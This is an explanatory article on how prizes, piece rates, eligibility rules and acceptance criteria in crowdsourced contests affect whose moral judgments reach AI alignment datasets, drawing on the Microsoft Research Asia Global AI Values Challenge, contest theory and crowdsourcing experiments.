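# How incentive design in crowdsourced contests shapes the values in alignment datasets

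## How does a contest turn people's moral judgments into alignment data?

An alignment dataset is a set of examples that developers use to train an AI system to behave in line with human values, or to test whether it does. Many of the examples are dilemmas, which describe situations where values conflict and someone has to choose. Some researchers write the dilemmas themselves, some generate them with a language model, and some hire people to write or judge them. Others run a contest, which is an open call that rewards only some of the submissions. Before anyone enters, the organiser decides what to pay for, what to accept, and who may enter. Those decisions influence whose moral judgments reach the dataset and what the judgments are about.

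In a recent contest, the *Global AI Values Challenge* (May to August 2026), Microsoft Research Asia offered money for moral questions that current AI models could not answer well. There is very little research on contests of this exact kind, so most of what we can say about them comes from other kinds of contests, experiments on crowdsourcing (paying a large, scattered group of people for small pieces of work), and economic models.

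### What an entry looks like

An invented entry, in the question-answer-justification format of the Microsoft contest, might run:

> *Question.* Dana runs a small bakery. Tomas, who has worked for her for three years, has applied to cook at a nursery school and wants a reference. He is a good baker and his family needs the money. Twice last year he forgot to label a cake that contained nuts. He asks Dana to leave that out. What should she do? *Answer.* She should tell Tomas that she will write a warm reference that mentions the labelling mistakes. *Justification.* Dana owes Tomas loyalty, but her silence would put the children at risk, and they cannot protect themselves. Telling him beforehand lets him withdraw the request or explain the mistakes himself.

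The answer key is the answer that the dataset records as correct. Another contributor might have written that Dana should leave the mistakes out and talk to Tomas privately about allergens, since two slips in three years do not outweigh a family's income. Neither answer is absurd, but a model will be marked wrong if it gives the one that isn't the key. Before choosing an answer, the contributor also decided that a job reference is the sort of moral problem an AI system ought to handle, as opposed to, say, a debt between cousins.

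In training, a developer can show a model the question and adjust the model's internal numbers so that the recorded answer becomes more likely, then repeat this over thousands of entries. In another common method, people compare two of a model's answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that these annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" that guide alignment. They add that someone with power over the annotators, such as a project manager or a client, often chooses which values to prioritise. A contest organiser has that kind of power too, though people can decline to enter the contest.

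In testing, the developer hides the answer key from the model, asks it the questions and counts how often its answers match the key. One dataset can serve for both training and testing if the developer splits it. For *Geometry of Values* (2026), researchers wrote 20 everyday scenarios by hand and had OpenAI's GPT-4o model turn each into 200 dilemmas, which made 4,000 for each pair of values they studied. *Geometry of Values* reports a split of 3,200 dilemmas for training, 400 for adjusting the method and 400 for the final test. Every dilemma offers two actions, each backed by one of the two values, and neither action is better in itself. The correct answer is the action backed by whichever value the researchers chose beforehand to rank higher. If they reversed the ranking, every correct answer would flip. The key in such a dataset records a decision by its makers, and the test percentage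 shows how often the model's answers match that decision.

An answer key that records only a choice also can't be used to grade the reasoning behind it. MoReBench, a test set that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws on, addresses this by pairing each dilemma with an expert's rubric listing what good reasoning about it should consider. In one dilemma, a duty to refill a filter shared with housemates conflicts with a duty to get to work on time. The justification in a contest entry serves a similar purpose, but it is written by the contributor who chose the answer.

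### From eligible people to the model

Some people meet a contest's entry conditions, and some of those enter. The entrants write submissions, reviewers accept a portion of them, and a developer trains or tests a model on the accepted submissions.

The organiser can influence the data at most of these points. An eligibility gate, such as a rule that entrants must hold an institutional email address, determines who can enter. The reward affects who chooses to enter, how many submissions each person writes and how much care they take. The acceptance rule, meaning the tests a submission must pass before the organiser pays for it and adds it to the dataset, removes items near the end, but entrants who know the rule also write with it in mind. Some will engage in strategic gaming, which means satisfying the wording of the rule without supplying what the organiser wanted. The organiser may have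 no control over the last step, since any developer can reweight, trim or mix a dataset once it is public.

The steps multiply. For any group of people, say nurses or philosophers, the number of accepted items it contributes is

accepted items = N × e × s × a

where N is the number of eligible people in the group, e the share of them who enter, s the average number of submissions per entrant and a the share of those submissions that reviewers accept. Take 1,000 eligible philosophers and 1,000 eligible nurses, with made-up rates. If 10% of the philosophers enter, write four submissions each and get half of them accepted, they supply 200 items. If 5% of the nurses enter, write two each and get a quarter accepted, they supply 25. The philosophers are only twice as likely to enter, twice as productive and twice as successful, yet they end up with eight items for every one from a nurse. An email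 rule that shut out half the nurses would make it sixteen to one.

This is simple accounting and holds for any contest. It does not show that the dataset leans towards philosophers' values, because the two groups might write the same dilemmas and give the same answers. If their dilemmas or answers differ, the data will reflect self-selection, the difference between the people who choose to take part and those who could have. Microsoft Research Asia has published none of the four quantities for its contest.

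Datasets built without contests also have acceptance rules. For *D2VBench* (2026), a test set of value dilemmas from daily life, two annotators marked each candidate dilemma "Qualified" or "Unqualified", and disagreements went to value experts. The main criterion was whether the conflict of values was clear and close to daily life, so vague or sweeping dilemmas failed. This criterion is sensible for a test, but it makes a dilemma unlikely to be accepted if the hard part is working out which values are at stake. In a contest, prize money would depend on the same rule, and entrants would learn to write tidy conflicts.

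### Prizes, piece rates, wages and surveys

People use the word "contest" for arrangements with quite different incentives, and moral data also come from sources other than contests. The table compares the usual types of both.

| Method | What earns the money | Does one person's success hurt another's chances? | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order contest | Placing above other entries | Yes | Anyone eligible who chooses to enter |
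| Payment per accepted item | Each submission that clears the bar | No, unless the organiser caps the total | Anyone eligible who chooses to enter |
| Hourly annotation | Time worked | No | Workers whom an employer selects |
| Volunteering | Nothing | No | Anyone interested enough |
| Quota-sampled survey | Usually a fixed fee for finishing | No | Respondents recruited to fill set numbers by age, country and so on |

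In a rank-order contest, prizes go to the best entries in order, so an entrant's expected winnings depend on the quality and number of rivals. When entrants are instead paid a fee per accepted item and the standard for acceptance is fixed, they can ignore rivals, because the expected income from one submission is its chance of acceptance multiplied by the fee.

In hourly annotation, the employer usually chooses the items, so workers' morals influence the answers but have little effect on which questions are asked. Contest entrants choose the questions as well as the answers. Quota sampling, which some alignment datasets rely on, limits self-selection on the traits the organiser counts, but the respondents within each quota are still people willing to answer.

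Some contests collect no moral judgments. In PlurVaLLM's *Shared Task on Pluralistic Value Alignment Across China, Indonesia, and Sri Lanka* (2026), teams submit AI systems, which the organisers score on existing value-dilemma datasets. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveys thousands of people in more than 70 countries about AI. In its separate *Global Dialogues Challenge*, over 500 participants from 30 countries used the survey data to make stories, games, research papers and new benchmarks. The contest's incentives could not have changed the survey answers, because CIP had already collected them.

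### EthicsNet, an early prize

The idea of using prize money to get ethical data for machines dates back to at least 2018, when a group called EthicsNet ran the Guardians' Challenge on HeroX, a website that hosts prize competitions. Writing on the group's behalf in *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, Watson proposed a public dataset of good behaviour modelled on ImageNet, the labelled image collection that had greatly advanced machine vision. EthicsNet offered up to $10,000, split among as many as five winners, for ideas on how to build the dataset. It was not yet seeking examples of good behaviour.

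This rank-order contest was open to almost anyone. Entrants needed no qualifications and could come from any country, but they had to write in English. Judges marked proposals out of 100, with 30 points for viability, 20 each for innovativeness, quality and implementation, and 10 for considering the needs of several cultures. An entrant trying to maximize points would therefore have given cultural breadth the lowest priority. The HeroX page lists 176 teams, but three days before the deadline Watson counted almost 20 with a submission, about one in nine. Late entries may have raised that figure, but sign-ups are still a poor guide to how many people contribute. These numbers come from a contest about moral data, though entrants submitted designs.

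The first prize went to an entry that argued against the sort of dataset EthicsNet wanted. In *A developmentally-situated approach to teaching normative behavior to AI*, Worley reasoned that children learn right and wrong by acting and being corrected, first on particular cases and only later in general terms. If AI systems learn the same way, a fixed collection of solved cases will not be enough. Worley proposed collecting feedback from people while they use an AI assistant for other purposes, and choosing partners so that the feedback would come from several cultures. He accepted that these people would contradict one another and did not settle how to resolve the contradictions. His scheme has no entrants or prizes, and who contributes depends on who uses the product.

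A week before the deadline, Worley posted a version of the entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, and urged readers who had a better idea to submit it. Someone who cared only about the prize money would not have recruited rivals. This is one man's behaviour, but it is a reminder that people enter contests about ethics for reasons other than the prizes.

EthicsNet later moved towards an app. Hack4Impact UIUC, a student group that worked on it, says it designed questions to learn about users' morals and background, including a political compass. EthicsNet does not appear to have released a dataset.

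### The rules of the Global AI Values Challenge

Microsoft Research Asia collects the dilemmas themselves and pays for them differently. Its contest ran from 6 May to 31 August 2026, with registration from 7 May, according to its event page, *Global AI Value Challenge* (2026). Microsoft Research (2026) posted a Chinese announcement on 28 May, and the English event page followed on 9 June, more than a quarter of the way through the entry period.

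The contest was open worldwide to individuals and teams. Microsoft Research Asia aimed it at students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty, chiefly from the humanities and social sciences: psychology, sociology, philosophy, ethics, law, literature, journalism and communication. It also welcomed people whose work combines AI and the social sciences. Entrants had to register with an organisational email address, such as a university one, and pass an eligibility review. Microsoft Research Asia has not said publicly what it checks in this review.

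Each entry consists of an original question about values, an answer and a justification. The question must come from real life; abstract thought experiments do not qualify. Reviewing then takes place in two stages:

1. AI models attempt the question. Only entries that the models "cannot answer correctly" go forward.
2. Academic experts from fields such as psychology, philosophy and computer science judge the survivors on difficulty, originality, logical soundness and the quality of the justification. Their decision is final.

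The AI stage filters questions by difficulty, as did Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of expert-written academic questions. For moral questions, the filter needs an answer key, which is most likely the contributor's own answer, and no expert has reviewed that answer yet. Microsoft Research Asia does not publicly name the models or explain how it marks their answers.

Contributors receive RMB 200 or RMB 500 (roughly $30 or $70) for each accepted question-answer pair, depending on what Microsoft Research Asia calls the "quality and impact" of the contribution. They also get a certificate of participation, public recognition for contributing to the dataset, and priority access to information about internships with the laboratory's Societal AI group. For a student, the recognition and internship information could easily be worth more than the cash.

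The laboratory describes this as a competition, but there is no first prize. An entrant whose dilemma clears both stages earns the same fee however many other people's dilemmas do, and no public rule caps the number of accepted pairs, in total or per person. Entrants could still end up competing with each other, because reviewers who judge originality may turn down the second of two similar dilemmas and may award the RMB 500 rate by comparing entries. The fees also create a trade-off between quantity and quality. Someone who can write three passable pairs in the time that one outstanding pair takes would earn RMB 600 from the three and RMB 500 from the one, provided that reviewers accept them all.

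The two English pages describe the contest somewhat differently. Microsoft Research Asia calls it "invitation-based" on the challenge site but "an open research initiative" on the event page. Only the event page includes practitioners among those invited, and only the challenge site mentions an eligibility review. The challenge site offers priority information about internships, while the event page goes further and offers "opportunities for internships or research collaboration". A nurse or a lawyer outside academia could feel welcome after reading the event page, then give up after reading the challenge site.

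The pages also differ on whose values count. On the challenge site, the organizers ask for questions that current AI cannot answer in line with "the universal values and morality". The event page refers more loosely to human values and ethical judgment, while the Chinese announcement from Microsoft Research again uses the term for universal values, 普世价值观. Yet on the challenge site the organizers also encourage people from diverse cultures to enter, because they say understanding values takes more than one worldview. These aims can conflict. A contributor who takes "universal" literally has reason to avoid dilemmas that people in Chengdu and Lagos would answer differently, but a diverse group of contributors is presumably wanted partly to supply such dilemmas. Whether the wording had any such effect is unknown.

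By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no results, dataset or full rules had become public. Entrants could see the detailed submission guidelines only after registering. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many people took part, where they came from, what share of entries the AI stage removed or how often the experts awarded the higher fee. Any account of how the contest affected the values in its dataset has to be inferred from the rules it did publish and from what happened elsewhere.

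## What does contest theory say prizes do to entry and effort?

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how a competition should divide £100 between first and second place. He proposed a ratio of three to one, but did not say what the organiser was trying to achieve. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) returned to his question with a model in which the organiser has a stated aim and self-interested entrants respond to the prizes. Most contest theory now uses models of this kind, and the results below come from them. The models were not designed for contests about moral dilemmas, so how far the results apply to an alignment dataset depends on how well the assumptions fit the people who write for it.

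### The all-pay model

In the standard model, every entrant spends effort but only the winners receive prizes. Economists call it the all-pay model, after auctions in which losing bidders also pay their bids.

Suppose n people compete for one prize worth 1, which goes to the best entry. Each person has an ability x, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. People know their own ability but not anyone else's. An entry of quality b takes b/x of effort, measured in the same units as the prize, so someone with ability 0.5 needs twice as much effort as someone with ability 1 to produce the same quality.

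How good an entry should a person write? Suppose everyone follows the same rule b(x), under which abler people write better entries. Someone who writes as well as a person of ability z would write beats one rival with probability z, and beats all n − 1 rivals with probability z^(n−1). Their expected profit is

z^(n−1) − b(z)/x

In equilibrium nobody gains by departing from the rule, so a person of ability x must do best by choosing z = x. Setting the derivative to zero at that point gives b′(x) = (n−1)x^(n−1). A person with no ability produces nothing, so b(0) = 0, and integrating gives

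b(x) = ((n−1)/n) x^n

This is a special case of the equilibrium formula that *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2021) uses for any set of ranked prizes. The table shows what happens to a strong entrant and a middling one when the contest grows from two people to ten.

| Ability | Entrants | Chance of winning | Quality of entry | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
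| 0.95 | 2 | 95% | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 63% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The strong entrant works harder in the larger contest because it is likely to include someone of similar ability. The middling entrant makes almost no effort, since all nine rivals would have to be weaker for that entrant to win. Only people with an ability above about 0.93 work harder in the larger contest than in the smaller one.

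Increasing the number of competitors from two to ten raises total expected quality from 0.33 to 0.82. It also raises the share of that total supplied by the most able tenth of the population, from 27% to 69%.

In a contest for moral dilemmas, "ability" would mean how easily someone can produce what the judges reward. A philosophy student who has written dozens of essays for similar readers would count as very able, while a ward nurse who has faced harder choices but rarely writes about them might not. A large contest with one prize would push the student to polish their entry and give the nurse almost no reason to write one.

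### One prize or several

Moldovanu and Sela assume that the organiser wants the highest total quality from a fixed budget. They prove that if a contestant's cost rises in proportion to quality, or more slowly, the whole budget should go to the winner, whatever the distribution of abilities.

A three-person version of the example above shows why. With a single prize of 1, total expected quality is 0.50. If the organiser splits the money into two prizes of 0.5, entrants with ability below 0.5 write better entries and those above 0.5 write worse ones. At ability 0.25, quality rises from 0.010 to 0.026. At 0.95, it falls from 0.57 to 0.17, because a strong entrant now only has to avoid coming last. The total drops to 0.25 because the gains among weaker entrants are smaller than the losses among stronger ones.

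Several prizes can work better than one when each improvement takes more effort than the one before. The ablest entrants will already have made the easy improvements, so a bigger first prize gets little more from them, while a second prize draws easy improvements from everyone else. In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, with three contestants and effort that rises with the square of output, the best split is about 63% for first prize and 37% for second. They also mention the economist Avinash Dixit, who offered $20 to whichever student kept clapping longest at the end of his course. After testing how painful clapping becomes, they recommend several prizes.

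Writing dilemmas probably fits this pattern, with each improvement taking more effort than the last. Most people could describe a conflict from their own work in twenty minutes, but answering the last serious objection to their solution might take days. If so, organizers who want a lot of good material should not put all the money on first place. The theorem shows only that several prizes may be better, though, and the right split depends on how effort rises with quality, which nobody has measured for moral writing.

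Some organisers care only about the best entry. For this goal, Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011) prove in *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* that winner-take-all is the best fixed division of the prize money, assuming that quality is skill multiplied by effort. It beats, for example, the two-thirds and one-third split that the programming site TopCoder used. They also show that the best entry in a winner-take-all contest accounts, on average, for at least half of the total quality. A company that needs one algorithm discards the rest, but a dataset can include the losing entries if they are good enough to use.

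These results all assume that people adjust how hard they work. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, instead study people who decide only whether to enter, either because they already have an entry, such as a holiday photograph, or because they will do their best once they take part. If entering costs everyone the same, the organiser should give equal prizes to many people. With a budget of $10,000 and an entry cost of $50, there would be somewhat fewer than 200 prizes, each worth a little over $50. A single large prize works poorly here because most people expect to lose and stay away.

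Which assumption fits depends on who is contributing the dilemma. A nurse with a case she has thought about for years is like the traveller with a photograph. She needs a reason to send it in more than a reason to improve it. Someone who sets out to invent dilemmas for money is closer to Moldovanu and Sela's contestant. A contest that attracts both would need enough prizes to bring in people like the nurse, and enough difference between the prizes to motivate those who write for money.

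### Minimum standards, entry fees and shortlists

An organiser can also refuse to reward anything below a certain quality, as Netflix did when it offered a million dollars for an algorithm at least 10% better than its own. In the two-person example, suppose the organiser accepts only entries of quality 0.25 or more. For people with an ability below 0.5, the effort of reaching that standard outweighs the expected prize, so they submit nothing. Someone at 0.5 raises the quality of their entry from 0.125 to 0.25, and someone at 0.95 goes from 0.45 to 0.58. Total expected quality rises from 0.33 to 0.42, even though half the population has dropped out. Chawla and colleagues show that, for a broad class of ability distributions, a winner-take-all contest with a suitable minimum produces a best entry at least half as good as the one the best conventional procurement auction would produce.

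An entry fee also discourages weak entrants, but its effect on the total is less certain. Moldovanu and Sela note that a single prize with a well-chosen fee is ideal when costs are proportional to quality. In their example with one prize and costs that rise faster than quality, any fee reduces the total, and adding a second prize works better than charging a fee.

Ghosh and McAfee (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, model a contest in which potential entrants have the same ability and each decides whether to take part. They assume that even a poor entry takes some effort, because the entrant has to read the rules and understand the task. They prove that paying everyone a little to enter does not improve the best entry, even if more people take part, because the money comes out of the winner's prize and so weakens the incentive to work hard. A subsidy may still improve the average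 contribution. Charging each entrant a small fee and adding the proceeds to the prize can improve the best entry, because the fee keeps some people out and gives the rest a larger prize to compete for.

Their analysis treats recognition separately from money. An organiser can't take attention from the tenth-best contributor and give it to the best, the way it can with money. In their model, quality improves throughout when every contribution except the lowest-ranked gets as much attention as possible. This suggests that the organiser of a dataset contest should give public credit generously, even if it has to be more selective with cash prizes.

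Shortlists restrict entry more directly than fees, because the organiser picks who may compete. Two papers by largely the same team examine contests in which the organiser ranks registrants by ability and lets only the top few work on entries. Both papers' main comparisons assume that cost is proportional to quality, but their conclusions differ.

*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) models contests in which finalists learn that they have qualified but not how good the best rejected person was. To get the best single entry, the organiser should admit two finalists and offer one prize. The gain over a contest without a shortlist grows with the logarithm of the number of registrants. To maximise total effort, the organiser should admit a fixed share of registrants, never more than about 32% in a large contest, and give equal prizes to all the finalists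 but one. The gain then grows in proportion to the number of registrants.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Everyone Can Submit*, assume instead that the organiser announces the cut-off, so every finalist knows the lowest ability a rival could have. Two finalists and one prize are still best for the top entry when the contest is large, but the gain is only a third, however many people register. A single prize is now best for total performance too. The number of finalists doesn't affect that total, because stronger competition makes each finalist do more, which exactly offsets the loss of the people eliminated.

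The modest result is safer to rely on than the larger gains. According to the 2026 paper, earlier models of shortlists, including the team's own 2025 model, often lack a guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and without one their formulas for how entrants behave don't apply. Even the modest result requires the organiser to judge ability before anyone has written anything, whereas entries in the Microsoft contest are judged after they are finished. If that contest did admit only two finalists, the dataset would contain the moral judgments of only two people.

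### Paying for every accepted item

A data collector usually wants many adequate entries. Elkind and colleagues analyse an organiser who counts only how many people meet a set standard. The best rule is to divide the prize money equally among everyone who meets it. If the organiser limits the size of each prize but not the total, everyone who meets the standard gets the maximum prize, which is the closest contest theory comes to payment per accepted item.

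A fixed fee has a large effect on a middling entrant. Suppose the organiser offers the ten people with abilities between 0 and 1 a fee of 1 for any entry of quality 0.5. Someone with an ability of 0.6, who would have produced about 0.005 in the winner-take-all contest, now produces 0.5, because the cost of 0.83 is less than the fee and no rival can take the fee from them. However, the organiser would expect to pay five fees instead of one prize. People with abilities below 0.5 still contribute nothing, and those with abilities far above 0.5 produce exactly 0.5.

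In practice nobody knows for certain whether an entry will pass. A person enters if

(chance of acceptance × reward) + non-cash benefits > cost of writing the entry

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) shows that when people search for something that earns one of them a prize, such as a software flaw, only those whose costs are below a threshold take part. The threshold falls as more people join, because each then has a smaller chance of winning, and inviting more people can even make it less likely that anyone succeeds. A fixed fee per item avoids this problem as long as one person's success does not reduce another's chances.

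If reviewers accept 10% of entries (the real rate is unknown), an entry at the lower Microsoft fee of RMB 200 is worth RMB 20 on average. Someone who spends three hours on a dilemma then earns about RMB 7 (roughly one US dollar) an hour, while someone who has a language model draft one in five minutes earns RMB 240 an hour, assuming the same chance of acceptance.

A machine draft would probably have a lower chance of being accepted. But the person using the language model can submit 36 drafts in the three hours the careful writer spends on one entry, so the two earn the same hourly rate if one draft in 360 is accepted. At a 1% acceptance rate, the person using the model still earns RMB 24 an hour. Over thirty hours, the careful writer submits 10 entries and expects one to be accepted, while the other person submits 360 and expects between three and four to be accepted.

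Few people would spend three hours on a dilemma for an expected RMB 20, so the careful writers must be taking part largely for other reasons. Microsoft Research Asia gives the certificate and public recognition only to contributors whose work passes review, so a contributor should multiply their value by the chance of acceptance too. If a student values them at RMB 1,000, the expected reward for a first entry rises to RMB 120, or RMB 40 an hour. A second certificate is worth much less. Recognition is therefore a stronger incentive to write one dilemma than to write ten, whereas the cash incentive is the same for each entry. The pleasure of working through a hard moral problem doesn't depend on the reviewers.

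The same reasoning explains why contributors tend to do just enough to clear the acceptance bar. Once someone has decided to enter, another hour of work is worth only the fee multiplied by the increase in the chance of acceptance. Suppose a second hour raises that chance from 10% to 40%, and a third raises it from 40% to 45%. The second hour is worth RMB 60 and the third RMB 10. A contributor who values an hour at RMB 30 stops after two, even if the third would have turned a passable justification into an excellent one. If reviewers are unpredictable, contributors will do a little more for safety, but they will still aim only to clear the bar.

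The RMB 500 rate sets a second, higher standard. For an entry that is sure to pass, each extra percentage point in the chance of earning the higher rate is worth RMB 3. This could make the third hour worthwhile for people who know the higher standard and are already close to it. People who cannot tell what reviewers mean by "quality and impact" have less reason to try, and entries would then cluster at the lower standard.

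When review is unpredictable, contestants can also earn money by luck. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) study open competitions in which people or AI agents submit changes to a shared solution and a scoring program measures the improvement. They prove that if scores contain random error and the organiser never takes money back, any rule that pays for real improvements also pays something, on average, for changes that do nothing. In their own test, a check with random error accepted a change 8 out of 20 times even though it only renamed a variable. They suggest charging a fee per submission at least as large as the average amount a submission earns by luck.

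If a worthless dilemma had a 1% chance of earning RMB 200, a fee of RMB 2 would remove the expected profit from submitting it. A careful contributor with a 10% chance would give up a tenth of the expected RMB 20. The proof assumes numerical scores with well-behaved errors, which reviewers of moral arguments don't supply, but the arithmetic holds for any lottery. The odds are harder to know in advance, and a fee could also deter honest people who underestimate their chances.

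Zanolini and Le also show that a fixed bonus for each accepted step encourages people to split one step into several. A contributor of dilemmas could similarly split one good case into three that differ only in detail, unless reviewers strictly enforced originality.

AI assistance raises another problem for flat fees. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) model contestants who can put in creative effort, which is more effective for people with expertise, or routine effort, which AI makes more productive for everyone. Steeper prizes draw out more creative effort until AI is strong enough that all the contestants rely on routine effort and their results no longer show who has expertise. The evidence comes from nearly 1,500 programs submitted to competitions on the data-science site Kaggle before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't confirm what happens when AI is strong. If the model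 is right, though, a flat fee that keeps middling contributors in the contest also does little to reward the expertise that a machine draft lacks.

### Paying for variety

In most contest theory, the goal is to maximise either the quality of the best entry or the total quality of all entries. A dataset of values also needs dilemmas that come from many parts of life, involve different values and are written by people who would see them differently. A hundred excellent dilemmas about lying to a colleague would have high total quality, but they would not test a model on caring for elderly parents.

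A flat fee does not correct this. A contributor who wants money will choose the subject with the highest expected fee per hour. If workplace dilemmas take one hour, dilemmas about elderly parents take three, and both are equally likely to be accepted, the second kind would need three times the fee to be as attractive. There is some evidence from design tasks that rewards narrow what people make. *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a reward aligned with the stated goal slightly but significantly reduced the diversity of each participant's designs.

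*Inducing Variety* (Letina and Schmutzler, 2019) studies how a buyer can get inventors to try different approaches. It models the possible approaches as points on a line from 0 to 1. One point is ideal, but nobody knows which, and an invention is worse the further it lies from that point. Two inventors each choose an approach, and the buyer takes the better result.

With a fixed prize, both inventors choose the middle. If one chose 0.25, the other could choose a point just to the right and win nearly three-quarters of the time, so each has a reason to move inwards until they meet. The buyer would prefer them to spread out. If the ideal is equally likely to be anywhere, two inventors at 0.5 miss it by 0.25 on average, while the better of two at 0.25 and 0.75 misses by only 0.125.

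Letina and Schmutzler's solution is a "bonus tournament". After everyone has seen the results, each inventor asks for either a low price or a high one, and the buyer chooses the best combination of quality and price. An inventor can charge the high price and still win only if their result is much better than the rival's. Two inventors with similar approaches never produce results that differ by that much, so the chance to earn the high price leads them to try different approaches. The buyer controls how different these are by choosing the gap between the two prices.

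In a contest for dilemmas, the middle of the line would be the kind of dilemma that everyone expects judges to like. The analogy suggests rewarding entries that are far better than others on some problem, rather than slightly better on a typical one. But the buyer in the model keeps only one result, and variety is useful because it improves that result, whereas a dataset includes every accepted entry and the variety is itself a goal.

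The finding about fixed prizes also depends on the two inventors being alike. Letina and Schmutzler acknowledge that inventors with different beliefs about what will work would spread out somewhat anyway. With four or more inventors, a fixed prize produces some variety, but less than is ideal, and adding a second prize increases duplication. Protopappas and Rietzke (2025) find in *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers* that a fixed prize can achieve the ideal variety if the suppliers have sufficiently different specialisms and are otherwise evenly matched.

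People who contribute dilemmas are specialists of this sort. A nurse can write about a hospital ward more easily than about a courtroom, and the reverse is true for a lawyer. The same flat fee would therefore lead them to different subjects, but only if both entered the contest.

An organiser can also pay for coverage directly. One way is to reserve a fixed share of the prizes for people with a given characteristic, as in one version of the model in *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026). Another would be to adapt the rule that Zanolini and Le recommend for measured progress, which pays contestants only for what each accepted step adds to the state of the art. In a dataset of moral dilemmas, the first one about caring for a parent with dementia would then earn far more than the fiftieth. A scoring program can measure how much faster a piece of code runs, but to measure how much a dilemma adds,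 the organiser would first have to decide which parts of moral life the dataset ought to cover and how much each is worth.

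## What have experiments found about paying for contributions?

Contest theory predicts how self-interested people respond to prizes, and researchers have tested parts of it by changing the pay, the prizes or the number of rivals. They paid for corrected typos, translations, software and logos. None of the experiments below paid anyone to write a moral dilemma, so applying their findings to alignment datasets means extrapolating from other kinds of work. The findings about who enters should still apply fairly well, but those about quality are harder to apply because nobody can check a moral answer the way they can count typos.

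### Does higher pay buy better work?

In 2009 Mason and Watts published two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for small sums. Higher pay led workers to do more work but did not improve its quality. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring: better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them. However, a quota, which pays for completing a set amount, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

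A fee per accepted dilemma is a piece rate with a quality check. Raising the fee would probably bring in more dilemmas, since the effect of pay on quantity does not depend on how anyone measures quality. An organiser could also try a quota, such as RMB 1,000 for five accepted dilemmas instead of RMB 200 for each, though nobody knows whether a quota's advantage would hold for writing that takes hours.

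Higher pay improves some kinds of work. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 typos. The base pay was 50 cents. Some workers got nothing more, some got an extra dollar regardless of how many typos they found, and some got the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Both kinds of bonus raised the average number of typos found by 1.3. Because not everyone earned the conditional bonus, it cost about 36 cents per additional typo found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional one.

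Ho and colleagues suggest that the unconditional $1 bonus helped because workers feared rejection, which on Mechanical Turk means no pay and a worse reputation, and took more care when more money was at stake. The researchers removed that fear for some workers by promising the 50 cents to anyone who found a single typo. Among workers without a bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer typos than those who weren't, a drop about as large as the gain from the unconditional bonus.

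Entrants in a dilemma contest have more reason to fear rejection, which may make them more careful than the fee alone would, if they know what being careful involves. In a follow-up with 585 workers, Ho and colleagues offered some a bonus for finding five typos and others a bonus for finding 25% of the typos that other workers found. The article had 20 typos, so the two targets were nearly the same, but the second group found 1.9 more. They did not know how many typos there were, so they may have kept looking to be safe. Microsoft's vague "quality and impact" standard is less likely to have this effect, because a writer of dilemmas cannot do better simply by rereading the page.

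A bonus for finding every typo that others had found produced no clear improvement, perhaps because the standard was so high that some workers gave up. A bonus of only five cents on top of the 50-cent payment made no difference either. By that measure, Microsoft's higher fee is easily large enough for contributors to notice.

Ho and colleagues then tried performance bonuses on three other tasks:

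| Task | Workers | Did people who spent longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | Yes, by 0.42 typos a minute | 1.3 more typos found |
| Spotting differences between pictures | 800 invited | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers a minute | Better than with any fixed payment |
| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No | No significant improvement |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 400 | No | No significant improvement |

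The bonuses helped on tasks where workers who spent more time tended to do better. Workers without a bonus already copied 95% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but listening for longer did not help people who could not understand the accent.

Writing a dilemma is probably partly like proofreading and partly like transcription. Another hour can improve the justification or remove an ambiguity from the question, but it cannot give a student the experience of deciding which patient gets the last bed. A bonus may therefore improve the argument more than the realism of the case. Ho and colleagues recommend piloting a task by paying a small group a fixed sum and plotting the time each person spends against the quality of the result. An organiser could do this with dilemmas, using judges' scores for quality, but the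 plot would then show whether extra time raises scores from those particular judges. It could also mislead if people who write well happen to enjoy the task and spend longer on it.

### Do bigger prizes attract better people?

Workers on Taskcn, a Chinese crowdsourcing site, compete with one another, unlike workers on Mechanical Turk, who usually don't. A client posts a task with a prize, anyone can submit an entry, and usually one entry wins. For *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* (2014), Liu, Yang and colleagues posted 120 texts to translate from Chinese into English and 28 small programming problems on the site in June 2009. They randomly assigned a prize of 100 yuan to half the tasks and 300 yuan to the rest.

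The larger prize attracted about ten more entries per translation task, of which three were real translations and seven were machine translations or copies of earlier entries. Over the whole experiment, 85% of the 3,671 translations were machine-translated or copied. Machine translations were worth submitting because they took almost no time to produce, as is true of dilemmas drafted by a language model. The machine-translated and copied entries were easy to recognise in 2009, when raters typically gave machine translations a 2 on a seven-point scale and real ones a 5. Reviewers would probably find it harder to recognise a dilemma written by a current language model.

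The bigger prize did not lower the share of real entries. Three in ten of the extra entries were real, compared with about one in seven overall. But the organiser had to pay three times as much and read more junk to get the extra real ones.

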